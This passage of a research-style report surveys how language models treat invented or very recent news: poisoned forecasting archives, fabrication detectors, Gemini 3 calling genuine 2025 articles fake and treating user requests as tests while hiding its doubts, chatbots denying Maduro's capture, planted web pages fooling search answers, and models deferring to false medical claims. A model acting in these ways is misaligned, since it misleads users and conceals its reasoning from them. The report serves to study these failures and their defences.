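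False articles also had less influence on longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of share-price questions, a false article reversed 72% of the forecasts it contradicted for the next seven days and 54% for the next thirty.

### Doubts that do not affect the answer

Each forecast came with a short rationale. Zhang and Stadie had Gemini 3.7 Flash classify the rationales for the share-price questions and checked a sample themselves. When the system retrieved news once and made a single forecast, the invented event was the stated reason in 95% of rationales, and only 6% included doubt about whether it had happened.

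The instructions partly explain this. They included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and should be weighed critically, but they also required the model to always give a number and to explain it in two or three sentences. This left little room to express doubt about the fine.

A more elaborate system raised doubts more often but seldom acted on them. The researchers rebuilt the AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents search and forecast separately before a supervising model reviews their work. In 29% of the runs with a false article, the supervisor noted that only one report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the system's rules let the supervisor replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

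Contradictory articles did not make the models more cautious either. For a question about the chipmaker Texas Instruments, the researchers supplied one invented report of a large contract with Apple and another of a government lawsuit over price-fixing. GLM-5.3 Flash predicted a rise of 4.0% when the contract report came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit report did. Across 614 forecasts made with two opposing invented reports, the models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their rationales but never hedged about the direction.

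### What carries over to a user's message

The models received these articles through retrieval, or in the form of retrieved passages, rather than from a user who typed or pasted them. The main obstacle is the same however the article arrives. When a user pastes in an article, the model is certain to receive it, so the tests in which the researchers placed the article directly in the transcript are a closer match than those in which the system had to find it.

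Other differences make the 82% and 74% figures poor estimates for chat. The forecasting prompt presented the passages as news, with dates and sources, and told the model to rely on them along with what it could have known at the time. A user's message might be one sentence with no source, which gives the model less to rely on. But a user who pastes in one article gives the model no genuine coverage to weigh against it. A chat model can also ask where the news came from or attribute it to the user, which the forecasting task did not allow.

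Attributing a false story to a well-known source may do little to make it more persuasive. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models on 500 forecasting questions. A single false article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% mark. The same set of false articles shifted probabilities by an average of 21 percentage points whether they were attributed to major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the archive. If chat models behave in the same way, adding "according to Reuters" to an invented story would not make it much more persuasive, but a genuine Reuters report would gain little from its origin either.

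Lu and Zhang also found that these small models responded strongly to harmless additions. In one system, adding five balanced articles on the topic pushed 30% of eligible forecasts upward past 50%, compared with 74% for five false articles arguing for "yes". The false content therefore accounted for considerably less than the full 74%.

### Asking the model whether an article is fabricated

A simple precaution would be to ask the model whether an article is real before using it. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 975 passages from the share-price experiment, one in five of them fabricated. They showed four models each passage on its own, along with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones.

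How useful such a warning is depends on how common fabricated news is. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 articles are fabricated. The models would flag 98 of the 100 fabricated articles and about 4,520 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only about 2% of the flagged articles would be fabricated. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

odds after a flag = (1 / 99) × (97.9% / 45.7%) ≈ 2.1 / 99

The last column of the table applies this calculation to each model.

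| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Share of flagged items fabricated, if 1% of news is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1% |

GLM missed some of the fabrications, but an article it flagged was more likely to be fabricated than one Claude flagged, because GLM raised far fewer false alarms. If half of the news were fabricated, 68% of the articles flagged by the four models together would be fabricated. The assumed share of 1% is only an illustration, and the true share among articles that users paste into chats could be higher or lower.

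A user can learn much more from the absence of a warning. In the same 10,000 articles, the models would leave 5,380 unflagged, and only about 2 of those would be fabricated. This low rate applies only to wholly invented reports like the ones in this test.

The models performed much better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated. They picked the right one in 94% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The models can evidently detect some difference between genuine and invented articles, but their threshold for labelling a passage as invented is too low when they judge it alone. When exactly one passage is fabricated, they don't need a threshold, because they only have to pick the passage that seems most likely to be invented.

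A rough calculation shows how much the hint helped. To single out the fabrication with separate yes-or-no answers, a model would have to flag it and clear all four genuine passages. If its answers were independent of one another, this would happen in

0.979 × (1 − 0.457)⁴ ≈ 0.085

or about 9% of cases. Nobody can give a model such a hint in an ordinary conversation. A user who pastes in one article also leaves the model with nothing to compare it to.

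When asked directly, the models nearly always call the invented article fabricated, but only 6% of their forecasting rationales questioned the event. The models also doubt nearly half of genuine news, so if they acted on that doubt every time, they would reject a great deal of true information. The same problem appears when a model disbelieves a user's accurate report of recent events.

### What the defences cost

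Zhang and Stadie measured that loss by using the question to filter out every passage the model judged fabricated before it made the forecast. On 100 share-price questions, the filter cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%. It removed 99.7% of the false articles, but also 34% of the ordinary genuine passages and 47% of the fresh genuine articles used for comparison. The last figure is the most relevant to users who paste in true breaking news.

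The filter also affected forecasts when no false article was present. It changed 27% of the decisions, although rerunning the unprotected system changed 18% by chance.

In another defence, called partitioned retrieval, the researchers divided the news archive into eight parts. The system made one forecast from each part and reported the median, so a single article could influence only one of the eight forecasts. The reversal rate fell from 82% to 14%. With no false article in the archive, the defence changed 21% of decisions, compared with 9% for a repeat run without it, and it weakened the system's response to new, genuine news by about a third.

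| With no false article present | Filter | Partitioned retrieval | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by the defence | 27% | 21% | 29% |
| Decisions changed by a plain repeat | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Genuine passages discarded | 34% | None | 39% |

The combination needed 48 model calls per forecast, compared with one for the simplest system. It also raised the share of forecasts too small to act on from 62% to 76%. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy on share prices, but forecasts over a few days are so close to guesswork that a loss of several points could go unnoticed. An attacker who knew about the defences could still get some false articles past them.

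Partitioned retrieval requires control of the whole archive, so systems that search the open web can't use it. It also can't be applied to a single article in a user's message. A chat service could use the filter, but at these error rates it would reject nearly half of users' true reports of recent events.

### Declining to judge

A model can decline to judge a claim it cannot verify. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise when the evidence is insufficient. They gathered 737 news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 claims about them, which human reviewers checked. The tested models received the evidence available three days before the event made headlines, on the day or three days afterwards, and labelled each claim real, fake or ambiguous.

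The reviewers found that the evidence available three days before the headlines could not settle 3,698 of the claims, or 84%. The correct label for these was "ambiguous", even if later reports proved the claim true. The table gives the share of all claims each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Three days before | Three days after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 77.3% |
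| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% | 69.4% |

A program that always answered "ambiguous" would score 84% on the early evidence, more than any of these models, so a high early score does not by itself show good judgement. Llama-3.1-8B scored well early but labelled only half of the claims correctly once evidence was available. GPT-5.2 did reasonably well at both times. Llama-3.3-70B often gave a definite verdict before there was evidence for one, but judged most of the claims correctly later.

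Xu and colleagues let models answer "ambiguous", which made it easy to withhold judgement, whereas the forecasting prompt required a number. A request for a letter to patients is closer to the forecasting prompt, since the user has asked for a finished text and not whether the withdrawal took place.

### Naming the prompt as the source

A model can write the letter and still make clear that the news came from the user. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often small models attribute supplied facts in this way. They wanted to stop the attribution and get models to treat a false fact as their own knowledge, so that safety researchers could study how a model behaves when it believes something false.

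The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the supplied fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in the reasoning or the answer. A response that follows a false fact but attributes it to "the provided facts" does not count. The term refers only to behaviour. A low belief rate can mean either that the model rejected the fact or that it used the fact and named the source.

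The unmodified models had belief rates close to zero on tasks that required them to use the fact, such as fixing a program or estimating a quantity. When Qwen3-8B followed a false fact in these tasks, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. In another test, with 80 facts, it followed the false fact in 30% of all responses. It did so without naming the prompt in 8% of all responses, or roughly a quarter of those that followed the fact.

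Sutradhar and Roger then trained the models on documents that treated thousands of false facts as true, placing the relevant fact before each document. Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions about new false facts rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

Facts dated after the training cutoff were an exception. On every task that required using a fact, the trained models treated these facts as their own knowledge less often than models trained separately on each fact did. The researchers think this is because a model with no earlier knowledge of an event attributes the information to the text it has received. If they are right, a model that has learned nothing about an event is less able to reject a false report but more likely to say where the report came from.

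In one example, the prompt stated that the actor Tom Hanks had retired in February 2026 to run a pottery business in Maine. When asked about his upcoming films, a trained Qwen3-8B replied that there were none and presented the retirement as established fact. It also gave the name and location of a pottery studio, neither of which was in the prompt.

When the researchers replaced the one-sentence fact with a news article or a policy document, the trained Qwen3-8B named its source more often, and its belief rate fell from 77% to about 40%. After further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, the rate was 69% or higher in every format. Training can therefore make a model less likely to name its source, and a developer who rewarded confident, uncluttered answers might cause this by accident.

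The models in these experiments had between 7 and 27 billion parameters and received every fact in a labelled block. The results therefore don't show how often a leading chat model would attribute the news of the Tarvolex withdrawal to the user who reported it, or whether it would still do so after the user copied the letter.

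## When models reject true news or the correct date

If Tarvolex were a real medicine and its manufacturer had withdrawn it the day before, a model that dismissed the news as a hoax would leave patients taking a drug that damages the liver. Making models more suspicious of recent news makes this error more likely. Zhang and Stadie found that 98% of invented passages were flagged, but so were 46% of genuine ones. At those rates, a model that rejected everything it flagged would make fewer mistakes than one that believed everything only if at least about a third of the news it received was false.

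### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, had tried the model the day before and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. A review of the model, *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, reproduces Karpathy's account. He gave the model news articles, images and Wikipedia entries from 2025, and it called them all fake. It accused him of producing them with generative AI and pointed to supposed "dead giveaways", such as tiny details in Google image thumbnails.

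Karpathy later noticed that the search tool was off. Once it was on, the model searched the web and reversed its position. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes the model's apology, which states that its "internal clock was wrong" and attributes the error to training data that ended in 2024. Models often misdescribe their own training, so this explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Karpathy suspected that the cause was an early version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt.

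Under Bayes' rule, a large amount of genuine evidence can fail to change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener gives odds of 1 to 999 that the year is 2025, and an article dated 2025 is 100 times more likely to appear if the year is 2025 than if it isn't. One article raises the probability to 9%, and a second independent one raises it to 91%. But Karpathy's articles were not independent, because he supplied all of them. If he were faking them, that would explain every one, so the twentieth would add little to the first. The user does not control search results, which is a good reason to give them more weight. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 weighed the evidence this way.

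### Treating the present as hypothetical

An out-of-date system prompt cannot explain every report about Gemini 3. The same review quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI and used the model to edit it. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's written reasoning placed that date in the future and treated the newsletter as fiction. It also treated the existence of OpenAI's GPT-5 as doubtful. The model then returned the edits without mentioning any of this. Another user reported that Gemini often treated the date as doubtful while helping with programming, and sometimes its search results as well.

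A user reported a similar problem with an earlier model in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum. According to the post, the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the computer's clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised, then wrote that 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) found the same pattern in Gemini 3.0 Pro in February 2026, with search working. Asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the news reports from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality. In its reasoning on a question about the most advanced language models, it called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 fictional. When asked about the vice president hosting Charlie Kirk's show, it concluded that the search results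 were simulated and that it was probably taking a test. It planned to answer as though the results were true and to add a disclaimer only if necessary.

Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, although it took a lot of time and text to get there. A user who read only the answer would not have known about the doubt, but the doubt can still affect what the model writes. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model proposed in its reasoning to present a forecast, drawn partly from lists of scheduled events, as current news. An answer written this way could report a cancelled event as having taken place.

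Blair suspects that Google trained the model so heavily on tests that it treats ordinary requests as tests. This fits the reasoning that Kaufman quotes, but it is an outsider's guess. The reports come from people who noticed something odd and wrote about it, so they don't show how often the problem occurred.

### Two measures of a model's current year

A seemingly obvious remedy is to state the date in the system prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the effect of doing so extends, using two measures of which year a model treats as the current one.

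The first, the declarative current year, is the average answer when the researchers ask for the current year in ten different wordings. The second, the associative current year, comes from verb tense. A model that receives the words "In 1960 there" will usually continue with "was" or "were", whereas "In 2040 there" makes "is", "are" or "will" more likely. The associative current year is the first year y for which

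P(past tense | "In y there") < P(present or future tense | "In y there")

Across 13 models without training to follow instructions, this year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. The declared year became stable only after instruction training. Before that training, OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording. Afterwards, it answered 2023 for every wording.

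The researchers then stated a current year in the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B with extra training on dated system prompts named the stated year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the stated year in only 1.7%.

The second figure depends heavily on the choice of years. It is six matches out of 351, and the implied year was always between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must have been among those 12 years. No chat service would give its model a date of 1900 or 2223. For dates a few years after the training cutoff, which are the ones that matter in practice, the two measures sometimes agreed. For example, both produced 2029 when the prompt gave that year.

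The mismatch also appeared in larger models when van Adrichem and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter OLMo2 and nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The largest Qwen model declared the right year every time, and its verb tenses matched in 53.3% of cases, the best result of any model. A smaller Qwen model also declared the right year every time, but its tenses matched in only 1.1% of cases. Retraining OLMo2-1B on text with all the years shifted changed the declared year, but the implied year matched the target in only one of eight attempts. Direct edits to the model's parameters could change either year, but no single edit changed both.

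The study included no Gemini, Claude or OpenAI models. It also did not test whether a model whose two years differ is more likely to reject true news, so it doesn't explain Karpathy's conversation. But a developer who checks a dated prompt by asking the model what year it is learns only about the declared year.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. An Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) was online by 8:35 that morning, New York time. Within hours of the raid, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. These answers appear in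 CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center, which studies technology and journalism. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) describes forum posts from people who had shown ChatGPT screenshots of the headlines, which it dismissed as fakes or rumours. The Spanish newspaper reports that the denials continued for most of the day and had stopped about 24 hours later. On 5 January the Tow Center asked ChatGPT Wired's question again, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Republic World (2026) also put one set of questions about the capture to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and found most of them accurate.

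The European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that some viral photographs of Maduro under guard came from Google's AI tools. A user could have sent ChatGPT one of these fake pictures of an event that had happened. Even if the model had rightly questioned the picture, it would have been wrong to conclude that Maduro was still in power.

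### Expected behaviour or a product defect

Wired called the false denials "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it tested. The Tow Center disagreed. It argued that ChatGPT's answers would have been consistently outdated if the cutoff were the real constraint, yet ChatGPT answered correctly two days later. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. The Tow Center therefore blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It called the failure a product defect because companies advertise web search as the feature that keeps answers current.

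The second test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because far more coverage was available by 5 January. Claude and Google answered correctly on the day of the raid, which supports the Tow Center's case better because it shows that a chatbot could already get the news right. Perplexity's own account also points to how its service handled the question. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the query as "likely fraud" and so given it fewer computing resources, which CJR notes could have produced an answer from old data.

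The training cutoff explains why the model had no record of the raid, and the failure to search explains why it still had none, but neither fully explains the wording of the denials. Having no record of an event after the cutoff is no evidence that the event did not happen. Even without searching, the model could accurately have written that its information ended in 2024 and that it could not confirm the report. The denials instead labeled true reports as misinformation, and the Tow Center warns that such answers may persuade people that someone has manipulated them.

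### How a service decides whether to search

A model can search only if the operator allows it. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes search as a tool that the developer must enable. Employers can also turn search off in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, an employee cannot use search if any of their assigned roles has it set to "off", even if another role allows it.

When search is available, the service still has to decide whether a message needs it. Anthropic lets the model decide when to search, based on the prompt. Anthropic's servers run the search and add the results to the transcript, and the model can search again before it answers. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may" search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also start a search themselves, within the limits of their plan.

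Services don't search for every message because searching costs money and delays the answer. According to CJR, automated routing systems use signals in the prompt and its context to determine whether to search, and the companies don't disclose how these systems work. Levante-EMV suggests that free versions are more likely to skip the search to save time, but gives no measurements.

This arrangement can fail when the news is surprising, because the system has to detect that its stored answer may be out of date before it decides to search. A model trained on years of text in which Maduro is president already has an answer to whether he is still in office, so it may not search. The request for a letter about Tarvolex might be even less likely to trigger a search, because it is a writing task rather than a question about the news. A user who wants the claim checked can explicitly ask for a search.

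### When the news is minutes old

Search can settle many claims about events after the training cutoff because it brings in evidence that neither the user nor the model wrote. If the manufacturer had withdrawn Tarvolex yesterday, a search would probably find a notice from the regulator. Finding nothing would also be evidence against the claim, but its strength would depend on how much time had passed since the supposed withdrawal.

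Suppose, for illustration, that the withdrawal is as likely to be real as not, and that a search for a false one finds nothing 99% of the time. If a search made a day after a real withdrawal would miss it 5% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability that the withdrawal is real from 50% to about 5%. If a search made ten minutes after would miss it 90% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability only to about 48%. A model that treated the ten-minute result like the one-day result would reject true news whenever a user heard it early.

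Some services cannot find very recent reports. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for organisations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT uses stored web content instead of searching the live web. A copy of a news site stored before an event contains no reports of it.

The first true report may also come from an outlet that a model tends to distrust. Lai cites Michael Jackson's death in 2009, which the celebrity news site TMZ reported nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. When models in Lai's experiments wrongly called entertainment stories fake, they sometimes dismissed entertainment journalism as generally weaker evidence.

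Lai also tried to correct this by instructing the models to act as fact-checkers for entertainment news. The instruction cut DeepSeek-V3.2's false alarms by about half, with no detectable loss in its ability to catch fake stories, but had little effect on GPT-5.2.

### When the page found is false

A search can also return a page of invented claims. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website ranking technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten seven and a half at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that does not exist. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Claude did not, although Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become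 the World’s Best Anything* notes that it may just have been slower to find the page.

The deception was easy because hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists before, so Germain's page had almost no competition. A second invented article, about traffic police who were good with hula hoops, also worked. The interviewer searched for it during the conversation, and Google's AI summary described the imaginary officers.

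Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival claim to the title, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this mainly to the number of pages that already mentioned the first claim, including the BBC article that exposed it as false. If that is right, the debunking helped keep the rival claim from replacing the first, and the failed attempt is poor evidence that the services had become better at detecting invented pages.

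The answers later changed. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's summary said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT mentioned Germain's title, called it a misleading or humorous invention, and linked to the original page and later coverage. By then the services could find articles explaining the hoax, but no such articles would exist on the first day of a new hoax.

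Businesses use the same method for profit. Germain found AI answers that repeated a cannabis company's false statement that its sweets had no side effects, and others that relied on promotional material about hair transplants and retirement investments. A false page about Tarvolex would have even fewer competing pages than these, because the drug does not exist. If the user at the medical practice had read about the withdrawal on such a page, a search would lead the model to the same page, and its letter could cite that page as if it independently supported the user's claim.

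## False details in medical questions and records

The user at the medical practice may have reported the Tarvolex withdrawal in good faith, after reading a false web page or mishearing the name of a real medicine on the telephone. Honest mistakes are common in medicine. Patients misremember their diagnoses, staff type the name of a test as it sounded, and doctors copy errors from old entries into new records. A model receives the same words whether a false detail is an honest mistake or deliberate. Mahmud Omar, a physician who has led several studies of the problem, says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that false medical details easily mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental".

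The fullest measurements of how models handle false details come from medicine, partly because researchers can fix the right answer in advance. If they invent a disease, they know that any description of it is wrong without consulting a panel of experts. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) argue in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that such panels are an unreliable standard. They cite a comparison of chatbots in which the three orthodontists who set the benchmark agreed only moderately with one another. Medical researchers can also use large databases of real hospital notes.

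However, a patient who misremembers a diagnosis will usually name a real disease rather than an invented one, and a model can't tell from general medical knowledge that this patient doesn't have it. The model could notice the mistake only if something else in the conversation, such as a list of medicines, pointed to a different illness.

### One invented detail in each case

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary patients. Each vignette contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and physicians checked them all. A model failed when it elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining a disease that does not exist.

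When given no warning, the models elaborated on 50% to 82% of the invented details. This is a form of accommodation, since the vignette presents the test or disease as real. Each vignette had a short and a long version with the same medical content. The models failed slightly more often on the short versions, perhaps because the invented detail made up more of the text.

They also tried setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to zero, so that the models always picked the continuation they rated as most probable. This brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the failures were seldom due to chance and that elaborating on the invented detail was usually the models' most probable response.

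### A one-line caution

A one-line warning in the prompt that the information might be inaccurate worked better, reducing the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its failure rate falling from 53% to 23%.

Omar and a partly different team later ran the test on GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o (2024), and reported the results in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). Without a warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail more often than GPT-4o did, but the warning had a much larger effect on GPT-5.

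| Model | Failures without the caution | Failures with the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six earlier models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

A warning made a similarly large difference to the commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's tests. If models can question a detail but seldom do so unless warned, their failure rate without a warning reflects habit more than a lack of knowledge, and developers could change that habit through instructions or training.

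A less favourable explanation is that the caution might make a model doubt everything unfamiliar, including real but rare tests and diseases. These experiments cannot rule this out, because every vignette contained an invented detail and the researchers counted only what the models did with it. A model that questioned every unusual test name would have scored perfectly. The risk of doubting something real is greatest for tests and medicines that doctors began using after the model's training cutoff.

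Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of every 1,000 medical questions contain an invented detail, and that a caution reduces the model's failure rate on these from 65% to 8%. Suppose the caution also leads the model to question a genuine detail in 5% of the other 980. It would then prevent about 11 errors and raise 49 unnecessary doubts. That could still be worthwhile if resolving a doubt takes a minute and an error leads to the wrong treatment, but weighing the two requires measuring both rates.

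### False advice in hospital notes

A larger study by Omar's group appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, but reports of its size differ. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release from Omar's institution, Mount Sinai, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. A Lancet commentary that appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models. The larger figures are almost certainly right, because HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that 158,000 of the prompts used neutral wording, which is exactly 7,900 for each of 20 models but does not divide evenly by nine.

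*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* (2026) uses three kinds of material: discharge notes, health myths and simulated vignettes. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each discharge note, a real document written by a hospital when a patient leaves. Physicians also selected 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums. The remaining cases were simulated vignettes containing misleading medical claims.

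The neutral prompts asked whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. Other prompts presented the same text with one of ten kinds of bad argument, such as a claim that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience fully endorsed the recommendation. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim.

| Material and wording | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All material, neutral wording | 31.7% |
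| Discharge notes, neutral wording | 46.1% |
| Social media myths, neutral wording | 8.9% |
| All material, "many people support this" | 11.9% |
| All material, endorsement by a senior clinician | 35% |
| All material, warning of serious consequences if ignored | 34% |

The overall figure of about 32% depends on the mix of material, and would have been lower with more forum posts. These prompts also asked directly about errors, whereas the earlier study gave models a case with no hint that anything was wrong. That made this task easier, so the drop from 66% isn't evidence of improvement.

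GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, elaborated on 53% of the invented details in the first but accepted only 10.6% of the false claims in the second, as Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*. The request to look for errors may not explain the whole gap, because the falsehoods also differed. The first study used names of things that do not exist, while the second used bad advice, much of which contradicts what a model has learned. Still, a hospital that tested a model by asking it to find errors could overestimate how well it would handle an error while summarising a patient's notes.

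Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, accepted 63.6%. Models with extra training on medical text consistently performed worse than general ones. One of these medical models, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

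### The effect of clinical wording

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, draws a broader conclusion about style from the gap between discharge notes and forum posts. He says in the press release that what matters to these models "is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The medical website Science-Based Medicine goes further and describes the result as though the researchers had presented the same false claims in both styles.

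The two sets contained different claims, however. The myths included rectal garlic and foods that supposedly work as well as prescription blood thinners. Such claims circulate widely, so a model's training data probably includes many rebuttals of them. The physicians wrote the false recommendations for the discharge notes themselves, and some sound harmless, such as avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. A careful reader would also find these harder to reject. The models accepted few of the false claims in the simulated vignettes either, which physicians had validated as realistic clinical cases. This suggests that clinical language alone is not enough to make a falsehood convincing.

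When prompts added a senior clinician's endorsement to the same claim, acceptance rose by only about three percentage points. This comparison is a fairer test of wording because only the claim's presentation changed.

Authority had a much larger effect in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026), which asked five current models to diagnose diseases of the mouth and jaw. When the prompt included a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell in every model. It fell further, to 35.5% overall, when the prompt attributed that diagnosis to a specialist. The specialist's endorsement multiplied the odds that a model would go along with the error by 2.92, which would raise a rate of 20%, for example, to about 42%. In *The Lancet Digital Health*'s study, the senior clinician multiplied the odds by only about 1.16.

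This may be because a model asked to find errors is more likely to examine an endorsed claim, whereas a model asked for a diagnosis can give the specialist's as its answer. Madiraju found the same tendency in arithmetic, where models objected less often to an unsupported premise that allowed them to finish the calculation.

Tests on medical images show similar results. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) reviews EchoBench, in which a confident user asks a model to confirm a wrong answer. The most resistant commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), gave up a correct answer in 45.98% of trials. Models gave in most often when the user claimed to be a senior physician.

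Acceptance fell by almost 20 points when the prompt stated that many people supported a recommendation, but this effect is harder to interpret. Popularity is not evidence that medical advice is wrong, so the models may have treated the phrase itself as a sign of a dubious claim. The lower acceptance raised their scores because every text contained a falsehood, but they might have rejected good advice just as readily if it had come with the same phrase. Science-Based Medicine reports that the models wrongly identified a logical fallacy in as many as 62% of the neutrally worded prompts, so some of their rejections were probably indiscriminate.

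### Grading errors by their consequences

The false recommendations in the discharge notes differed in how much harm they could cause, but a single acceptance rate weights them equally. Advice to avoid citrus fruit before a test would inconvenience a patient. Another false recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Girish Nadkarni, another senior author, told HCPLive that a patient who did this instead of going to an emergency room could die.

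Allaf and Ozcan tried to separate serious errors from minor ones. In May and June 2026 they put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models with no system prompt and no search. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that does not exist. It was the subject of 20 questions and a detail in 25 otherwise realistic ones, such as a fictitious type of brace named among real ones.

The researchers sorted errors by what a clinician who relied on them might do. An invented treatment protocol could change a patient's treatment, and an invented device could waste staff time. A false citation would make the answer harder to check without changing the treatment advice. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained unsupported content, but only 65 (13%) contained an error that could change treatment.

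| Model | Any unsupported content | The same, counting only citations confirmed missing | Could change treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

The first column exaggerates the problem by counting some citations as errors only because the automatic search for them failed. The stricter count reduces the total from 89.8% to 74.2%. Most of the difference between the models came from citations. Llama gave nearly 11 per response, and almost half were missing from the databases, while Claude gave three, and about 16% were missing. The models were much closer on serious errors, and the study was too small to rank them on these.

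Most of the serious errors occurred in responses to questions with false premises. These errors appeared in 26.7% of responses to questions containing something invented and 1.8% of responses to other questions. The rate was similar whether a question hid the invention among real details (24.8%) or asked about it directly (29.0%). Part of the gap between questions with and without inventions comes from the grading rules, which allowed a response to count as describing an invented protocol only if the question contained an invention. The rules would have missed a protocol that a model made up without prompting.

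The models expressed no uncertainty in 175 of the 225 responses (78%) to questions with an invented element. Claude hedged in 42.2% of its responses and Llama in 8.9%. A program detected hedging by searching for 36 patterns of wording, so it would have missed doubts expressed in other words.

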